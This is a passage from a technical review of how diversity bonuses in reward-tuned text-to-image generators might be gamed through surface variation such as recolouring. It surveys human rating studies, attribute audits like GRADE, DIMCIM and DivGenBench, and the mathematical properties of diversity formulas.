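The experiment would be even more useful if it measured composition. Onoda and colleagues show the best picture for each colour and random sets of 16 pictures for four prompts (a mechanical giraffe, a camera, a dragon and a fantasy garden), but they do not measure pose, viewpoint or layout. The coverage figures could therefore reflect either one dragon in seven colour schemes or seven different dragons.

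Either outcome is plausible. The colour score averages over all pixels, so repainting a large background would raise it efficiently without moving the subject. But MultiMaxPO can only make a kind of picture more common if the generator already produces it. If colour schemes and layouts come from the same patterns in the starting noise, as they do in SDXL, favouring more colours could also bring in more layouts. Counting the poses and layouts in pictures from before and after training would show which outcome occurred in this run.

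In a second experiment, Onoda and colleagues trained a generator to vary pictures of people across five perceived racial categories. A CLIP-based classifier supplied the reward, and two other classifiers served as held-out checks. Balance was measured on a scale where 1 means all five categories are equally common. The score from the training classifier rose from 0.423 to 0.659, while the held-out scores rose from 0.286 to 0.644 and from 0.494 to 0.771. Both held-out gains were larger than the training classifier's, the opposite of what one would expect if the generator had merely learned to fool that classifier.

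Signs of over-optimisation appeared when Onoda and colleagues varied $k$, the number of pictures in a set. All three scores improved up to $k = 5$, which matches the number of categories. Beyond that, the training classifier's score kept rising while the other two levelled off, so the researchers chose 5 instead of the value that maximised the reward.

The same experiment also shows how pooling pictures across prompts can make variety look better than it is for any one prompt. The overall balance improved greatly, but only 19% of the 16-picture sets made for a single prompt contained all five categories, up from 9% for the original generator. A generator that picked each category with equal probability would include all five in 86% of sets.

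## What do people see when they judge such image sets?

People shown eight pictures of the same astronaut in eight colour schemes can easily see that only the colours differ, but whether they call the set varied depends on the question they are asked. Human ratings can therefore reveal surface variation or hide it, and most published rating studies asked questions that can't separate it from deeper variation.

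### "Which set is more varied?"

Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, measured how much people's judgements of diversity depend on the question they are asked. They made test sets for ten pairs of subject and aspect, such as flowers and colour. For that pair, one set showed roses in eight colours, another showed eight kinds of red flower, and a third showed eight kinds of flower in eight colours. Raters saw two sets side by side and chose the more diverse one, or called them equal. The intended answer depended only on variation in the aspect, so raters should choose the roses in eight colours over the red flowers.

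When the question didn't name the aspect, raters gave the intended answer 30.0% of the time for sets of four pictures and 26.7% for sets of eight. Naming the aspect raised these figures to 82.5% and 53.3%.

The researchers describe the first result as chance level, but the published percentages also fit raters who all thought a new kind of flower mattered more than a new colour. Such raters would prefer the mixed set to the red flowers, which is the intended answer. They would also prefer the mixed set to the roses, where the intended answer is presumably a tie (the paper names a different pair as the tie, which contradicts its other rules), and the red flowers to the roses, which counts as wrong. They would therefore score 33%, close to the observed figure. If raters did think this way, a recoloured subject would not easily pass for real variety, even when nobody told them what to look for.

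Asking raters to first count the different values of the aspect in each set of eight raised their accuracy from 53.3% to 77.9%. Counting also makes it harder to pass off small differences as variety. In one set of eight chairs, made from prompts that named different materials, every rater counted only three or four kinds, because metal, iron and aluminium chairs look much alike. An embedding could still register small differences between them.

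With this counting question, Albuquerque and colleagues compared five generators on 86 pairs of a subject and an aspect, collecting 24,591 judgments, including those from trials. Excluding sets that raters called equal, the set with the higher Vendi Score was the one raters picked about 65% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to about 80% on the quarter of comparisons where the raters' counts for the two sets differed by more than four.

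The 80% figure offers limited reassurance about a diversity bonus, because the least varied sets in this comparison came mostly from generators that had drawn nearly the same picture each time. Every aspect of those sets was uniform, so almost any embedding could detect the lack of variety. A generator that games its bonus would vary the colours while keeping the poses fixed, so the aspects would no longer be uniform together. Albuquerque and colleagues found that Inception features were good at spotting near-identical pictures but poor at separating aspects, for example when the background changes and the animal stays the same.

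Adding text that named the relevant aspect did not solve the problem. The team gave embedding models that take both pictures and text a question such as "What is the colour of the flower?" along with each picture. These questions did not consistently work better than an irrelevant one about where the Eiffel Tower is, which suggests that the text had little effect on the embeddings.

### A million judgments, one aspect at a time

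*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind ACVA-Bench, introduced TPIPS, a metric trained to take the named aspect into account. T-DIG used TPIPS as its diversity reward.

Their data come from an odd-one-out task. A language model wrote three versions of a prompt, and FLUX.1-dev drew one picture from each. In an example from the instructions, all three pictures show a golden retriever in a park. The first is the odd one out for pose, because the dog lies down in tall grass. The second, with an overcast sky and a low camera, is the odd one out for lighting. The third has orange trees and a blurred background and is the odd one out for the colour of the trees, so no single answer about overall similarity can be right for all three aspects.

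People judged 24,342 of these triplets, usually on about ten aspects each, and cast 1,044,495 votes. The study scores a model by how often a randomly chosen rater would agree with its choice:

| Judge | Agreement across all aspects | Agreement on "most different overall" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| LPIPS | 46.2% | 53.9% |
| DreamSim | 50.5% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.4% | |
| TPIPS, embedding each picture separately | 64.1% | 66.5% |
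| TPIPS, comparing both pictures together | 64.7% | |
| Human consensus | 67.5% | |

DreamSim predicts people's overall impression almost as well as TPIPS does, but it is much worse at predicting their answers about particular aspects. This difference matters for the bonuses in DiverseGRPO and DRIFT. A generator that raises its DreamSim distance will probably also look more varied at first glance, so asking people for a general impression is a weak check on a DreamSim bonus.

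The human consensus figure needs some care. If $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are the shares of votes for each picture, Wang and colleagues define consensus as

$$y_1^2 + y_2^2 + y_3^2$$

For five votes split four to one, this gives 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. That is higher than the 60% agreement between two different raters from that group, because the formula can compare a person's vote with itself. A similar correction lowers the overall figure from 67.5% to about 59%. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore agrees with a typical rater about as often as another person would, and TPIPS agrees more often. A model that always picked the majority answer would match 80% of the votes in the four-to-one example, so consensus isn't an upper limit on a model's agreement with raters.

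Wang and colleagues built TPIPS by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a model that takes both pictures and text. TPIPS gives a similarity $s_{ij}$ for two pictures in the named aspect. In training, the similarity of two pictures determines how likely the third is to be the odd one out:

$$\hat y_1 = \frac{e^{s_{23}/\tau}}{e^{s_{23}/\tau} + e^{s_{13}/\tau} + e^{s_{12}/\tau}}$$

Here $\hat y_1$ is the predicted share of votes for picture 1, and $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the prediction. If pictures 2 and 3 have a similarity of 0.9, the other two pairs have 0.5, and $\tau$ is 0.2, the model predicts that 79% of raters will choose picture 1. Training adjusts the similarities until the predictions match the votes.

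TPIPS does not fully separate an aspect from the identity of the object. Wang and colleagues show this with a picture of two ducks and the aspect "number of objects". TPIPS gave pictures of two other ducks a higher similarity to it than pictures of two other things, although the number was the same. But it gave a much lower similarity to a picture with a different number of ducks.

If a reward used TPIPS to measure variety in number or pose, a generator might therefore earn some of the reward by changing the kind of object, where the prompt allows that. The duck example doesn't show whether colour also affects a pose score, which would matter more for surface variation.

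Another test suggests that TPIPS separates broad aspects fairly well. It used 48 pictures that combined four objects, four backgrounds and three styles, and measured how highly a model ranked pictures that shared a named attribute with the query. TPIPS scored 81.6 out of 100 for objects, 91.7 for backgrounds and 81.4 for styles. DINOv3, which doesn't let users specify an attribute, scored no more than 12.1 on any of the three. The test did not include pose or layout.

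### What users want varied

In a pilot for T-DIG, Khanuja and colleagues showed people ordinary generated pictures for 20 prompts and asked what they would like to vary. The example requests differed widely. For a scene of people sitting at a table with laptops and books, one person wanted different laptops and camera angles, another wanted the people to do different things, and a third wanted variety in ethnicity. Some requests were open-ended, such as "crazy endings" for a comic-book panel. A bonus based on one fixed distance can't match all of these wishes, and for some users a new colour scheme is the right kind of variety.

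The researchers then collected 405 pairs of a prompt and a requested aspect from 58 people who used the system. A separate group of raters saw two sets of four pictures side by side, one from T-DIG and one from another method. They scored each set from 1 to 10 for variety in the requested aspect and for prompt match. The mean variety scores, which differed between image generators, fell in these ranges:

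| Method | Variety in the requested aspect |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 2.4 to 3.9 |
| Scaling Group Inference | 3.2 to 5.1 |
| CADS | 3.9 to 5.1 |
| T-DIG before training | 5.6 to 6.9 |
| T-DIG | 7.4 to 8.3 |

Scaling Group Inference generates 128 images and keeps a small set that matches the prompt and varies widely in DINOv2 features. It still scored at most 5.1 with raters.

The gap between embedding distance and requested variety is clearest for CADS, which adds noise to the encoded prompt. On the three generators below, CADS had a higher rescaled Vendi Score with DreamSim than the version of T-DIG shown to raters, though the difference on FLUX.2 klein was tiny. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which raters found T-DIG's set more varied in the requested aspect and at least as good a match to the prompt.

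| Generator | CADS, DreamSim score | T-DIG, DreamSim score | Comparisons won by T-DIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.520 | 0.473 | 60.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.560 | 0.470 | 64.3% |
| FLUX.2 klein | 0.478 | 0.474 | 69.6% |

These results don't mean that the variation from CADS was superficial, because raters judged variety only in the requested aspect, which T-DIG received as input and CADS did not. If the request was for different seasons, four different layouts from CADS would not have raised its rating. CADS also started each picture from different noise, which tends to change the layout, while T-DIG used the same noise for the whole set. CADS may well have produced more structural variation than T-DIG, but the ratings did not measure that.

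Comments from people who used T-DIG come closer to describing surface variation. One user who asked for different styles of yukata, a light kimono, complained that they were "only varied with colors". Another got new cookies in new kitchens but always from the same camera position, and a third found that the birds' poses didn't change. The yukata varied in colour instead of design, much as they would if a generator were gaming a diversity bonus. But these are a few selected comments, and T-DIG's image generators had not learned from the diversity reward.

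### A general question about variety

The user study in *ImageReFL* (Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues, 2025) asked about overall variety. ImageReFL does not use a diversity bonus. It lets the original generator carry out the early denoising steps and a reward-tuned version finish the picture, much like the mixture that Jena and colleagues tested. It also trains the tuned version to improve real photographs partly covered in noise, so that this version learns to make its changes late.

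Twenty participants cast 4,800 votes. They saw a caption from a standard collection of 400 and two rows of pictures in random order, and three people judged each comparison. They chose the row that was more diverse, the row that matched the caption better and the more appealing row, with the option of no preference. These are ImageReFL's win rates against ReFL, an ordinary reward-tuning method:

| Generator and reward | More diverse | Better prompt match | More appealing |
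|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2.1 | 74.0% | 51.8% | 45.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | 74.1% | 56.5% | 73.3% |
| SDXL, HPSv2.1 | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.3% |
| SDXL, PickScore | 77.3% | 60.8% | 68.8% |

People clearly noticed the added variety, but the study can't show what kind they noticed. People answering the diversity question had to consider differences in "content, colors, composition, and other visual elements" together, so a row could win for its new colours or its new poses.

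ImageReFL's design makes structural variation likely, because for SDXL the original generator ran 35 of the 40 denoising steps, including those that determine most of the layout. This is an inference from the method. The votes can't confirm it, because they would look the same if only the colours had changed.

The automatic measure also rose in all four settings, but its gains did not closely match the votes. With SDXL and HPSv2.1, ImageReFL won 68.5% of the diversity votes, and its average distance between DINO embeddings was 38% higher than ReFL's. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PickScore, it won 74.1% of the votes, though the distance was only 21% higher. A win rate measures how often people see a difference, not how large it is, so a larger gain in distance need not bring a higher win rate.

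### The pattern gaming would leave in ratings

If a generator games its bonus through surface variation, raters should find its sets varied overall and varied in colour or background, but much the same in pose and layout. The invented figures below illustrate this for sets of eight pictures. The first column is an overall rating out of 10, and the others give the number of different values raters count.

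| Generator | Overall variety | Colour schemes | Backgrounds | Poses | Layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before tuning | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Tuned without a bonus | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Tuned with a bonus, gamed | 7 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Tuned with a bonus, working as intended | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The last two rows have the same overall ratings and differ most clearly in the counts for pose and layout. Raters might also give the gamed sets a low overall rating if they care more about the subject than its colour. That rating would disagree with the embedding score, which would itself be a warning. Such a disagreement seems less likely with a DreamSim bonus, because DreamSim follows people's overall impressions fairly closely. However, the images in the triplets behind that finding differed in several ways at once, and people might judge a set that differs only in colour more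 harshly.

Low counts for pose would not prove gaming, because some prompts allow few different poses and some generators rarely vary them even before tuning. T-DIG's users complained about fixed camera angles in pictures from generators that were not tuned in the experiment. The ratings therefore need to include images made from the same prompts by the original generator and by a version tuned without the bonus.

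Such a test would not take long. Raters in the study by Albuquerque and colleagues took 32 seconds on average to count one aspect in two sets of eight pictures and compare them. At that rate, five raters could compare two generators on 100 prompts and four aspects in about 18 hours of combined work.

The GARDO and DiverseGRPO papers report no such test. *GARDO* (He et al.) gives automatic scores and sample pictures but no human ratings of variety. Its "human-preference" scores come from reward models trained on earlier votes, so nobody looked at GARDO's pictures to produce them. *DiverseGRPO* (Liu et al.) also relies on automatic scores and examples. For a portrait prompt on which plain GRPO gave nearly identical faces, Liu and colleagues credit their method with "diverse stylistic interpretations". Variety in style is a real improvement on identical pictures, but surface variation would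 also produce it.

Liu and colleagues describe their 13% to 18% gain as an increase in "semantic diversity". *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of such methods, repeats the claim and attributes the figure to the Vendi Score, but in the original results it is a gain in DreamSim distance. T-DIG trained on a diversity reward and collected human ratings, but its raters judged only the aspect the user had requested, so their scores can't show whether other aspects, such as pose and layout, stayed the same.

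## What do audits of single attributes reveal?

An attribute audit measures variety one attribute at a time. A generator that changes only its colours gets a high figure for colour and a low one for pose, whereas an embedding distance merges the two. To run an audit, a person or a language model lists the attributes that can vary under a prompt and the values each can take. Another person, or a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures, labels every picture. A formula then turns the labels for each attribute into a measure of spread, usually Shannon entropy:

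$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of pictures with value $v$. The result, in bits, is 0 if every picture has the same value and $\log_2 n$ if $n$ values are equally common.

Suppose a generator makes 12 pictures of a dog in a park:

| Attribute | Labels | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Palette | 3 warm, 3 cool, 3 pastel, 3 dark | 2.00 |
| Background | 4 lawn, 4 trees, 4 pond | 1.58 |
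| Breed | 11 labradors, 1 poodle | 0.41 |
| Pose | 12 sitting | 0 |

The average is 1.0 bit. Another generator could also average 1.0 bit by splitting its pictures evenly between two values of every attribute, with six dogs sitting and six running. The averages alone don't show that the first generator never changes the pose.

A simpler measure is the number of different values, which raters counted for Albuquerque and colleagues. This is easy for people to use, but it gives the breeds above a count of 2, the same as an even split between labradors and poodles. Their benchmark also pairs each subject with a single attribute, such as apples with colour or trees with species, so it can't show colour becoming more varied while pose stays fixed for the same subject.

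Neither measure shows how attributes combine. If half the dogs are brown and half white, and half are sitting and half running, colour and pose each have an entropy of 1 bit, whether the generator draws all four combinations or only brown sitting dogs and white running ones. Labelling combinations would distinguish these cases, but four attributes with four values each have 256 combinations, far too many for 12 pictures to cover.

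### What generators vary by default

A fixed pose is evidence of gaming only if the generator would otherwise have varied it, and many generators vary little. *GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) audited 12 off-the-shelf models on 100 everyday subjects, such as cookies and suitcases. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote six prompts and about four questions, such as "What is the shape of the cookie?". Each model generated 100 pictures per prompt, and GPT-4o answered the questions for every picture. The score is the entropy of the answers divided by its maximum for the listed values, so it runs from 0 to 1.

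| Model | Six prompts pooled | One prompt at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| SDXL | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (2B) | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.47 | 0.32 |

The last column is closer to what a diversity bonus rewards, because the pooled score also counts differences between prompts. In 49% to 70% of the single-prompt audits, depending on the model, at least 80% of the pictures had the same value for the audited attribute.

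Rassin and colleagues trace much of this to training data. Captions tend to leave out whatever is typical, so a model learns to draw a yellow banana when the prompt says only "banana". Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.62 for diversity on captions from its training set, close to the 0.64 for the real pictures with those captions.

Rassin and colleagues also checked whether embedding-based measures track such labels, and the two they tested did so weakly at best. For three versions of Stable Diffusion, they measured how far the labels of generated pictures differed from those of training pictures, then compared this gap with Fréchet distance and recall, both computed from CLIP features. The gap's correlation with Fréchet distance was between 0 and 0.12, and with recall it was between −0.15 and −0.20. Recall should fall as the gap widens, so the negative correlation shows weak agreement, although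 Rassin and colleagues treat it as a sign of disagreement.

A generator may also be able to draw a pose that it rarely chooses. Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *DIMCIM*, measured these two things separately, using 30 subjects and 494 attribute values. They generated pictures from 930 plain prompts ("A table in a living room") and 14,641 detailed ones that named a value ("A metal dining table in a living room"). A vision-language model gave each picture a score for each value, and the program calculated

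$$S(a) = \text{mean score for } a - \text{mean score for the other values}$$

On plain prompts, the default-variety score is 1 minus the average size of $S$, so it is highest when no value dominates. On detailed prompts, the average of $S$ for the requested value shows how well the generator follows the request. FLUX.1-dev scored 0.785 for default variety and 0.326 for following requests, while the much smaller LDM2.1 scored 0.815 and 0.299.

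All the models mostly drew perched birds when the prompt named no pose, but a larger one, LDM3.5L, could draw flying birds on request. The models also followed requests for colours well. A diversity bonus might therefore easily bring out new colours, and the same could be true of some poses. However, a pose that the generator can draw on request may almost never appear under a plain prompt, which would leave GRPO nothing to reinforce.

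### DivGenBench and reward-tuned generators

Chen and colleagues built DivGenBench to measure the variety that reward tuning removes. It has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four dimensions, and scores each dimension with a different tool:

| Dimension | What the prompts ask for | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Portraits by age, ethnicity, gender and facial features | Average similarity of face embeddings (lower means more varied) |
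| Style | 27 art styles | Coverage of a collection of real paintings |
| Layout | Two to five objects of one kind | 1 minus the average overlap of object positions |
| Tonal | Levels of saturation, contrast and brightness | Sum of the standard deviations of all three |

To audit style, a program matches each generated picture to the closest real painting in a collection. It then estimates what share of the collection would eventually be matched if the generator kept producing pictures, and divides that share by the same estimate for a separate set of real paintings.

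For layout, an object detector draws a box around each object. The program matches the boxes in two pictures so that their total overlap is as large as possible, then divides that total by the number of objects in the picture that has more. The overlap of two boxes is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If the only box in a picture moves sideways by half its width, the overlap is 1/3, and the pair's variety score is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

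The layout score compares pictures made from the same prompt. In the other three dimensions, the prompts ask for different things, such as "black and white" or "neon colors". A low tonal score therefore means the generator ignores requests for different tones, which is related to diversity collapse but not the same. A generator could follow all those requests and still draw the same picture every time it gets the same prompt.

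The tonal score also leaves out hue, because Chen and colleagues calculate it from average saturation, average brightness and contrast. Images of an astronaut in orange, in teal and in violet could have nearly the same values on these measures, so changing the hue, the most obvious form of surface variation, might barely raise the score.

The comparison starts from FLUX.1-dev and uses HPS-v2.1, a human-preference model, as the reward. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO are versions of GRPO, SRPO is another reward-tuning method, and D²-Align is Chen and colleagues' own method.

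| Generator | Tonal | Layout | Style | Identity similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, before this tuning | 0.408 | 0.563 | 0.179 | 0.280 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.259 | 0.488 | 0.130 | 0.348 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.168 | 0.389 | 0.044 | 0.391 |
| SRPO | 0.352 | 0.580 | 0.234 | 0.259 |
| D²-Align | 0.412 | 0.636 | 0.253 | 0.251 |
| DanceGRPO with D²-Align's correction | 0.437 | 0.604 | 0.205 | 0.278 |

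D²-Align pays no diversity bonus. It changes the main reward instead, building on the observation that HPS-v2.1 overrates glossy pictures and that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowers their scores. Rather than choose such words by hand, the method learns a vector $b$ and applies it to the reward model's embedding of the prompt, $e$:

$$e_\pm = \text{normalize}(e \pm b), \qquad \tilde e = e_- + \omega\,(e_+ - e_-)$$

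With $\omega = 1.5$, the new embedding $\tilde e$ lies beyond $e_+$ on the line from $e_-$. The program first learns $b$ with the generator frozen, and then the generator trains on the corrected reward with $b$ frozen.

D²-Align tuned its generator for 20 steps, while DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO ran for 300, so the shorter run might explain some of the variety it kept. The last row of the table is a fairer test because it changes only DanceGRPO's reward. With the corrected reward, all four dimensions improved, including layout. But the HPS-v2.1 score, which DanceGRPO was meant to raise, fell from 0.361 to 0.319, losing most of its gain over the original generator's 0.310.

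Chen and colleagues then ran a user study with 80 sets of pictures, 20 for each dimension. Twenty people chose which of five generators best showed the requested variety and avoided repetition, so random choices would give each generator 20%. D²-Align came first on all four dimensions, including tonal variety (33.7%), style (37.3%), identity (35.2%) and layout. For tonal variety, people chose the original FLUX 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. For style, they chose FLUX 18.2% of the time and Flow-GRPO 8.6%.

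### Reward tuning removes surface variety too

Flow-GRPO's tonal score was 59% below the original generator's, and its layout score was 31% below. The two scores use different scales, so these figures don't show that tone suffered more than layout. The user study also found that tone and style suffered.

A bonus that restores tones lost in reward tuning repairs real damage. An audit might find that adding a bonus raised colour entropy from 0.5 to 1.5 bits, when the generator had 1.6 before reward tuning. That rise is evidence of gaming only if pose and layout stay as narrow as they were without the bonus.

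The loss of tonal variation is further evidence that surface variation can lower reward, though the size of the loss depends on the reward model. When Chen and colleagues added a CLIP score for prompt match, Flow-GRPO's tonal score rose from 0.168 to 0.316 and its layout score from 0.389 to 0.506. The tonal score doesn't measure hue, so varying hue could still lower either reward very little.

### Labelling errors can look like variety

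Rassin and colleagues asked three people to label each of 1,000 pictures, and GPT-4o matched the majority answer 90.2% of the time. That is good for a single picture, but if errors are independent and equally likely for every picture, a set of 12 has about a 71% chance of containing at least one. If one of 12 sitting dogs is labeled with the wrong pose, the measured entropy of pose is 0.41 bits, the same as the entropy of breed in the set with the lone poodle.

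More pictures don't remove this problem. Suppose an attribute never changes, has four listed values, and gets a wrong label 10% of the time, spread evenly over the other three. Its *GRADE* score would be about 0.31, close to FLUX.1-dev's average of 0.32. Real errors are probably rarer when the answer is obvious. On 1,800 pictures of cakes, GPT-4o agreed with people 99.5% of the time for SDXL-Turbo and 88% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. But error rates then differ between generators, so part of a difference in entropy may come from the labeller.

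Labelling errors that depend on the background are worse than other errors when an audit is trying to detect surface variation. Teotia and colleagues found that when they gave their scoring model the whole prompt, the living room in a picture affected the score for a metal table. They shortened the text to "a metal dining table" to reduce the effect. If a labeller called the same dog a husky in snow and a labrador on grass, the audit would count a change of background as a change of breed and report structural variation that wasn't there.

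Soft scores can also reward pictures that don't vary. If a labeller gives every picture 0.5 for wood and 0.5 for metal, then $S$ is 0 for both and default variety gets the top score of 1. Ten identical tables of unclear material would score as high as five wooden and five metal ones. Calculating entropy from one firm label per picture avoids this, but forces the labeller to guess when the material is unclear.

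Automatic labels have not always beaten embeddings either. Albuquerque and colleagues had PaLI, a vision-language model, answer a question about each picture in one word, then counted the different words in each set. Across all comparisons, this count agreed with raters about as often as the Vendi Score did. When the sets differed a lot, the Vendi Score on image-only embeddings did better. The version of PaLI they cite has only about 3 billion parameters, so larger labellers may do better.

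The DivGenBench layout score is subject to a similar error. Suppose two pictures each show three boats in the same positions, and the detector misses one boat in one picture. The similarity falls from 1 to 2/3, so the pair scores 0.33 for layout variety even though the layouts are identical.

### Attributes missing from the list

An audit can't detect a fixed camera angle unless it measures camera angles. Rassin and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limitation in *GRADE*, which uses a language model to write questions about the subject itself, such as the shape of a teapot or the species of a bear. *DIMCIM* mostly covers properties such as colour, material, type and state, and leaves out people. DivGenBench measures the position of objects but not their pose, so an animal could lie down, sit or stand inside much the same box with little effect on the layout score.

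The results also depend on the list of attribute values, because *GRADE* discards pictures that fit none of them. Of 1,000 sampled pictures, 115 (11.5%) fit none, usually because the subject was missing. Only three of the 115 had a real value that the list lacked, so the values were fairly complete for the questions asked. This check could not detect missing questions.

A list of attributes meant to detect surface variation would need to include pose, viewpoint, framing, layout and number of objects, as well as palette, background, texture and style. Auditors would also have to fix the list before seeing the results. Otherwise they could easily add attributes until one happened to vary, or drop one that didn't.

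### When the audit becomes the reward

Developers could reward an audit's score directly if the audit separates pose from colour well, and some have done this for single attributes. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) tuned Stable Diffusion 2 with a reward that is higher when a classifier finds the categories more evenly represented across a batch of pictures. *HoloFair* (2026) trained its own classifiers and introduced Fair-GRPO, which favours pictures from under-represented categories.

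Onoda and colleagues adapted that method as a rival to their own, MultiMaxPO. If $n_d$ of the $m$ pictures in a group belong to category $d$, each of them gets a reward based on

$$\log\frac{m - n_d}{n_d}$$

With 12 pictures in one category and 4 in another, this gives −1.10 and +1.10, so training makes the rarer category more likely.

With the counting reward, FLUX.1-dev learned to draw more men instead of balancing men and women. In a sample of the training prompts, which asked for neutral portraits, the original generator drew 91% women, so the reward favoured men. The test prompts named occupations, for which the original generator already drew 65% men, and training raised that to 71%. A generator rewarded for rare poses could likewise learn to draw more running dogs, even for prompts where most dogs already run.

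The generator can also exploit the classifier that labels its images. Onoda and colleagues used a CLIP classifier of perceived race in their reward, and on a test with known labels it labelled 212 of 500 White faces as Latino. With larger sets, the balance score from this classifier kept rising after the scores from two held-out classifiers had levelled off. Most of the improvement over the original generator was still real by their measures. Among the pictures on which all three classifiers agreed, balance rose from 0.284 to 0.695.

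FairFace, one of the held-out classifiers, measured a gain of 0.28 on the original test prompts, but only 0.12 when the prompts were reworded to ask for "a professional headshot". An audit that reuses the training prompts or the training labeller will therefore tend to overstate the gain.

A reward for structural labels can still favor trivial changes when some of the labeled values are easy to reach. As a hypothetical example, suppose the pose list includes "facing left" and "facing right". A generator could mirror one picture and earn a full bit of pose entropy without drawing a new pose.

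A reward for some attributes also doesn't protect variety in the others. *Debias Anything* (2026) observes that methods for balancing a sensitive attribute often reduce the variety of the output, while methods for increasing variety don't ensure balance. Conversely, Khanuja and colleagues rewarded T-DIG with TPIPS and found that long prompts let variety spread to aspects nobody had asked to vary.

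### Audits of generators trained with a bonus

Nobody appears to have published an audit of several attributes for a generator trained with an embedding-based diversity bonus. *GRADE* and *DIMCIM* audit off-the-shelf models, and none of the tuned generators in the DivGenBench comparison was trained with a diversity bonus.

The closest case is MultiMaxPO, where the held-out checks on perceived race amount to an audit of the rewarded attribute. Onoda and colleagues did not audit pose, framing or background in the same images.

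In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu and colleagues observe that plain GRPO repeats facial features, poses and font colours. Some of these attributes are structural and others superficial, but the paper doesn't report how much variation its bonus restored in each.

Newer comparisons have added more embeddings but no attribute labels. *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026) compares its method with GARDO and others, measuring variety with DINOv2 and a test for near-duplicates. It describes changes in appearance, style and layout only from sample pictures. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) introduces another way of preserving variety during tuning. In its study, 20 people compared pictures from this method with Flow-GRPO's and judged the new method's sets more diverse 82% of the time, but they were asked about diversity as a whole.

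*ReNFT* (2026) comes closest to having the pictures needed for a single-attribute audit. It compares DiverseGRPO with the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and plain Flow-GRPO, using 12 pictures for each of 100 prompts, and reports LPIPS, DreamSim and DINOv3 diversity. An audit could label the same pictures. Labelling each generator's 1,200 pictures for four attributes would cost about $6, based on the $0.12 per 100 pictures that *GRADE* reports for one attribute.

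## Can any embedding metric rule the gaming out?

No fixed distance between embeddings can rule out the gaming for every user, because users can disagree about whether the same two pictures count as different. A designer who asks for one logo in several colour schemes wants the orange and teal versions to count as different, while someone who wants new compositions does not. The metric's only inputs are the two pictures, so the distance is the same for both users.

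Let $d$ be the distance and $g$ a surface change such as recolouring, so that $gx$ is the recoloured version of picture $x$. If $d(x, gx) = 0$, recolouring earns no bonus, even when the designer asked for varied colours. If $d(x, gx) > 0$, a set of recolourings earns some credit. Friedman and Dieng describe a similar problem with the Vendi Score, where every set looks diverse if the similarity measure is too sensitive and no set does if it is not sensitive enough.

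### Changing the formula

*Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) proposes three requirements for any formula that turns distances into a diversity score. Monotonicity requires the score to rise whenever some distances grow and none shrinks. Uniqueness requires it to rise when a new item replaces a duplicate. Continuity requires that small changes in distance cause only small changes in the score.

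A diversity formula that satisfies uniqueness must reward recolouring whenever $d(x, gx) > 0$. Suppose a group contains two identical orange astronauts and no teal one. Repainting one of them teal replaces a duplicate with a new item, so the score must rise whatever else the group contains.

None of the fourteen existing formulas that Mironov and Prokhorenkova checked meets all three requirements, and some of the failures affect bonuses in use. For example, 16 points in a unit square reach their highest mean pairwise distance, 0.91, when four are stacked in each corner, while points spread across the whole square score 0.71. A generator trained to maximize mean pairwise distance could therefore settle on a few extreme looks and repeat them.

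The sum of nearest-neighbour distances, which underlies GARDO's bonus, has a different fault. It gives a higher score to fifteen copies of one point plus a single different point than to eight different points that each appear twice. Mironov and Prokhorenkova still expect the sum to work well as a training target because raising it pushes the closest items apart, but recolouring copies also pushes them apart.

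Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Kernel Diversity*, offer a formula that meets all three requirements for ordinary straight-line distances and is quick to approximate. It places a hill of volume 1 over each point and measures the total volume the hills cover, counting any overlap once. For two pictures at distance $r$, the score is

$$1 + \frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + 4\sigma^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ sets the width of the hills. Take the invented cosine distances used earlier, 0.2 for a recolouring and 0.5 for a new composition. For embeddings of length 1, these correspond to straight-line distances of 0.63 and 1.

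| Width $\sigma$ | Gain from recolouring | Gain from new composition | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 97% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.050 | 63% |

The ratio never falls below 63%, the ratio of the two distances, however wide the hills are. Squaring the distances would lower it to 40%, and ignoring every distance below some cut-off could lower it to zero. But a cut-off simply sets $d(x, gx)$ to zero, and it does the same to the distance of any new composition that falls below it. It would work well only if nearly all surface changes moved the embedding less than nearly all structural ones. In the *NearID* tests, changing the background often moved CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings further than replacing the object with a similar one did.

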